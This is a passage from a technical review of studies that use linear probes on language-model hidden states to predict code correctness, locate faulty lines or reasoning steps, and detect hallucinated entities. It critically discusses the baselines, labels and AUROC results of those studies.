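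### Predicting success before the code exists

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed only the last token of the prompt. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and solved about 40% of them on the first try. A linear probe predicted these successes with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. After Di Cicco subtracted everything in the hidden states that prompt length could linearly predict, the probe still reached 0.842.

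Di Cicco tested layers 29 to 36 of 36 and chose among them using only training data. Layer 30 was best, but scores across these layers differed by only about 0.005 in cross-validation. The experiment does not show how well the first 28 layers would have done.

Prompt length is a weak control, because the tasks also range from easy to hard. If a model solved 126 of 150 easy tasks, 45 of 150 medium tasks and 9 of 150 hard tasks, a score based only on difficulty level would have an AUROC of 0.86. Di Cicco's probe may capture more specific information about what this model can do, but the benchmark's own difficulty labels would be a much harder baseline to beat than prompt length.

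This result suggests that a detector may not need the answer to identify which tasks should go to a stronger model or a human programmer. Probing the prompt also avoids generating a program that will probably fail. But it can't help choose between several programs for the same task, because they share a prompt.

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) shows that a model's hidden states for finished code contain information that helps select a correct program from several candidates. It ranks the candidates using a direction in those hidden states. Taking the top-ranked program solved more problems than the model's ordinary output, and almost as many as had at least one working program among ten. The paper leaves open whether the direction reflects the program's logic or syntax patterns that tend to appear in correct code.

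### Locating the faulty line

To identify the faulty lines in each failing LiveCodeBench program, Klassert had a second model repair the program with as few edits as possible. If the repaired version passed the tests, the changed lines counted as faulty. In a manual check of 100 samples, these labels matched the visible bug in nearly 90%.

The probe scored every token, and each line received the highest score among its tokens. On data with both working and failing programs, line-level AUROCs ranged from about 0.73 to 0.76 across two models. Klassert then tested only programs known to be wrong. For Qwen3-Coder, at least one of the three highest-scoring lines was faulty in 81% of these programs, compared with 59% for a random ranking. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 71% and 38%. Scoring only the last code token of each line lowered the probe's figures to 74% for Qwen3-Coder and 62% for GPT-OSS-20B,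 so the most informative token in a line is often not the last.

The 81% hit rate is less impressive than it sounds because 42% of all lines in the failing Qwen3-Coder programs are labeled faulty. If every program had that share, three random lines would include a faulty one about 80% of the time. They actually do so 59% of the time, which implies that the faulty lines are concentrated in some programs, probably those that the repair model largely rewrote. Almost any ranking would succeed on these programs. Programmers most need help with programs that have one or two wrong lines, and the overall hit rate doesn't show how well the probe does on them.

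### Probing intermediate answers

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, checks it and tries another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled each intermediate answer as correct or incorrect. They split the chain of reasoning wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each part and compared it with the reference answer. They joined parts without an answer to the nearest part that had one.

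The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each part. That token is close to the exact answer but can come some distance after it. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with the exact answer tokens, or the last layer with other layers, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the earlier findings about which token and layer to probe.

For an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek derived from Llama, AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter version derived from Qwen, it was above 0.9 on AIME, the best result the researchers highlight. That test contained only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems, so the figure is imprecise.

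The signal grew stronger as an answer approached. In the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a part. It was 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower at the midpoint and 5 points lower 95% of the way through. Short replies show a similar rise. Accuracy is a poor guide here because 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so labelling every answer right would have been almost as accurate. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that the probe had learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

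Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model once an answer scored high enough. With a threshold of 0.85, the model generated 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, against 88.6% without stopping. For the same number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while using the probe gave 87.4%. They conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to use this information efficiently. However, a probe could also save tokens without checking each answer, by recognising easy problems, where the first answer is usually right.

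### Before the model commits to an answer

If a model's answer is set before the model starts reasoning, a probe can detect that answer long before the model writes it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests for this at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", using probes that predict whether the model will answer yes or no, regardless of which answer is correct.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of their reasoning on arithmetic problems from GSM8K and asked for the answer. The models could give the right answer after the first step on fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved. A model can lean towards yes or no without reasoning, but it usually has to work through a multi-step calculation to get the result.

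The point at which a model commits to an answer therefore varies. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trains probes to detect whether a model has no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one, using labels from experiments that cut the reasoning short. Stopping where the probes detected a final answer worked better than stopping after a fixed percentage of the reasoning.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a correctness signal within the first few reasoning tokens, even after the researchers balanced the data for difficulty. This is compatible with the GSM8K result, since a probe can predict success from a good start without any information about the final number.

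Kirin shows that a test of early prediction can easily include text that already states the answer. The original version cut each reply just before the line beginning "FINAL ANSWER" and averaged the hidden states of everything before it. On the logic task, a probe on these averages had an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.652 for the length and token probabilities of the same text. An audit of a large share of the replies then found that 56% of those audited contained the correct conclusion before the cut, so the probe could have been detecting whether a finished answer was correct.

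Kirin therefore repeated the test on the first 48 tokens of replies that had not yet stated an answer. The probe scored 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second, harder set of questions, a baseline that also included features of the question, such as the number of logical steps required, scored 0.681. The hidden states alone scored 0.683, and combining them with the baseline raised the score to 0.734. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states may add little information beyond the features of the question.

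Kirin found that the probe's ability to rank right replies above wrong ones to the same question depended on which reply committed to an answer first. When the wrong reply committed first, the probe ranked the pair correctly 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the other pairs, which is close to chance. The early tokens may contain signs that the model will soon commit to an answer. On GSM8K, the probe ranked same-question pairs correctly 53% of the time, too close to chance to show a signal.

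### Depth in a looped model

Kirin's model passes every token through the same 48 layers four times, so a probe can read the same layer on each pass. On a separate task, a probe had to pick the best of several finished answers, and a random choice would have succeeded 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probe succeeded 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. At two of the last layers on the fourth pass, it succeeded 64% and 61% of the time.

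Layer 8 on the third pass is a little over halfway through the 192 layer computations. The signal therefore seems to grow until about the middle and then stay level, without the decline that many ordinary models show near the output. In such a model, the layer number alone is not enough to identify a good place to probe, since layer 8 was one of the weakest or one of the best places depending on the pass.

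### Finding the step where reasoning fails

Zhang and colleagues could label intermediate answers, but most reasoning steps don't contain one. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, avoided this problem with number puzzles in which a computer can check whether the target is still reachable after each step. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve the puzzles, so they could probe every layer and component at many positions.

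Probes predicted the final outcome better than chance early on. Their performance then dipped slightly before rising to an AUROC of about 0.94 at the end. Probes on the hidden states and on the outputs of the attention operations and small networks followed similar curves. The high score at the end calls for caution because the model has by then written its final expression, and often a marker that it has succeeded.

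Nwadike and colleagues also added the directions they found to the model's hidden states, but this didn't consistently improve its answers. This was true even of directions they had optimised to make correct answers more likely.

In large models, researchers have to estimate where a chain went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, let two Qwen3 models continue from many points in their own failed solutions and counted how often they still reached the right answer. If V(t) is that success rate after step t, the best chance still ahead is

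V*(t) = the highest V at step t or any later step.

The failing step is the first at which V*(t) is 0.1 or less. Suppose the success rates after steps 0 to 5 are 0.6, 0.5, 0.05, 0.4, 0 and 0. The low value at step 2 doesn't count, because the rate rises back to 0.4 at step 3. The failing step is step 4, where V* falls to 0.

The researchers tested each layer and chose layers 23 and 24. A probe on these layers predicted whether the final answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and signs of backtracking, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

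Locating the failing step was much harder. Failures tended to occur late in the chain, with a median position 70% of the way through in the 4-billion-parameter model. In ten training runs, a probe trained to find the failing step never did better than a rule that always guessed the same relative position late in the chain. Averaging several probes beat the rule in one of two versions.

Flaws in the data may partly explain the negative result. Each success rate came from only 4 to 16 attempts, so many labels were probably off by a few steps. The hidden states also came from imprecise positions. In about half of the chains, the token meant to represent the final step was in an earlier one. Still, the experiment shows why a random baseline is too easy to beat. Klassert compared the line-level probes only with random rankings, and a rule based on a line's position or length might have come closer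 to the probes' performance.

### Labelling every name and date

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) labelled each person, place, date, citation or similar item separately, since one label for a whole biography would give little indication of which parts to trust. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for evidence on each entity. Entities with enough support counted as true, and those with too little or none counted as hallucinated.

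The labels contain many errors. In a sample of 50, a human agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with inserted errors, the system found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If a fifth of all entities were false and these rates applied, about 44% of the entities labelled as hallucinated would be true.

Obeso and colleagues cite the finding about exact answer tokens as the reason for their training method. In the phrase "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Training the probe to flag every token would penalise it for giving "born" a low score. They therefore gradually shifted the training loss towards the highest score in each entity. If the four tokens of a false phrase score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the average loss over the tokens is 1.58, but the loss on the highest score is only 0.11. For a true entity, the loss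 on the highest score is low only if all the scores are low. As with HaMI, the detector learns which token to rely on.

This applies the earlier finding without testing it, because the main results don't compare the highest score with the score at an entity's last token. The main results don't compare layers either. By default, the probe is placed 95% of the way through each model, much later than most of the best layers in studies of short answers.

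The next table compares the linear probe with the best of three uncertainty measures: average token probability, entropy and semantic entropy. HealthBench consists of medical questions that were not in the training data. On MATH, the score for a whole solution was the highest score anywhere in the reply.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: best baseline | Llama 3.1 8B: probe | Llama 3.3 70B: best baseline | Llama 3.3 70B: probe |
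|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| MATH | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

The probe's advantage in AUROC is large on long texts, from 0.09 to 0.23, but for the smaller model it disappears on TriviaQA and MATH. Training small additions to the model's own weights along with the probe raised the AUROC on long factual texts to 0.894 and 0.905, but this can change what the model writes. Even with these additions, the probe found only about 70% of the hallucinated entities when it was set to wrongly flag 10% of the true ones.

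Probes trained only on short answers from TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts. Probes trained on long texts lost less than 0.05 when tested on short answers. A detector developed on questions like the one about Connecticut's capital may therefore miss many of the errors in a long report.

The detectors also worked on text from other models, where their AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on the original model's text. Obeso and colleagues infer that the detectors mostly respond to general signs of factual accuracy, which fits the earlier cross-model results on short answers.

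Scoring an entity is easier than locating a false passage, because the evaluation specifies where the entity begins and ends. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) instead labels each token as the start of a hallucinated span, its continuation or neither, so a detector has to find where the span begins and ends as well as judge whether it is hallucinated.

Neither kind of label suits every error. In "Hartford is the capital of Vermont", both names are real and only the relation between them is false. In such cases, Obeso and colleagues' annotator sometimes labelled a whole phrase.
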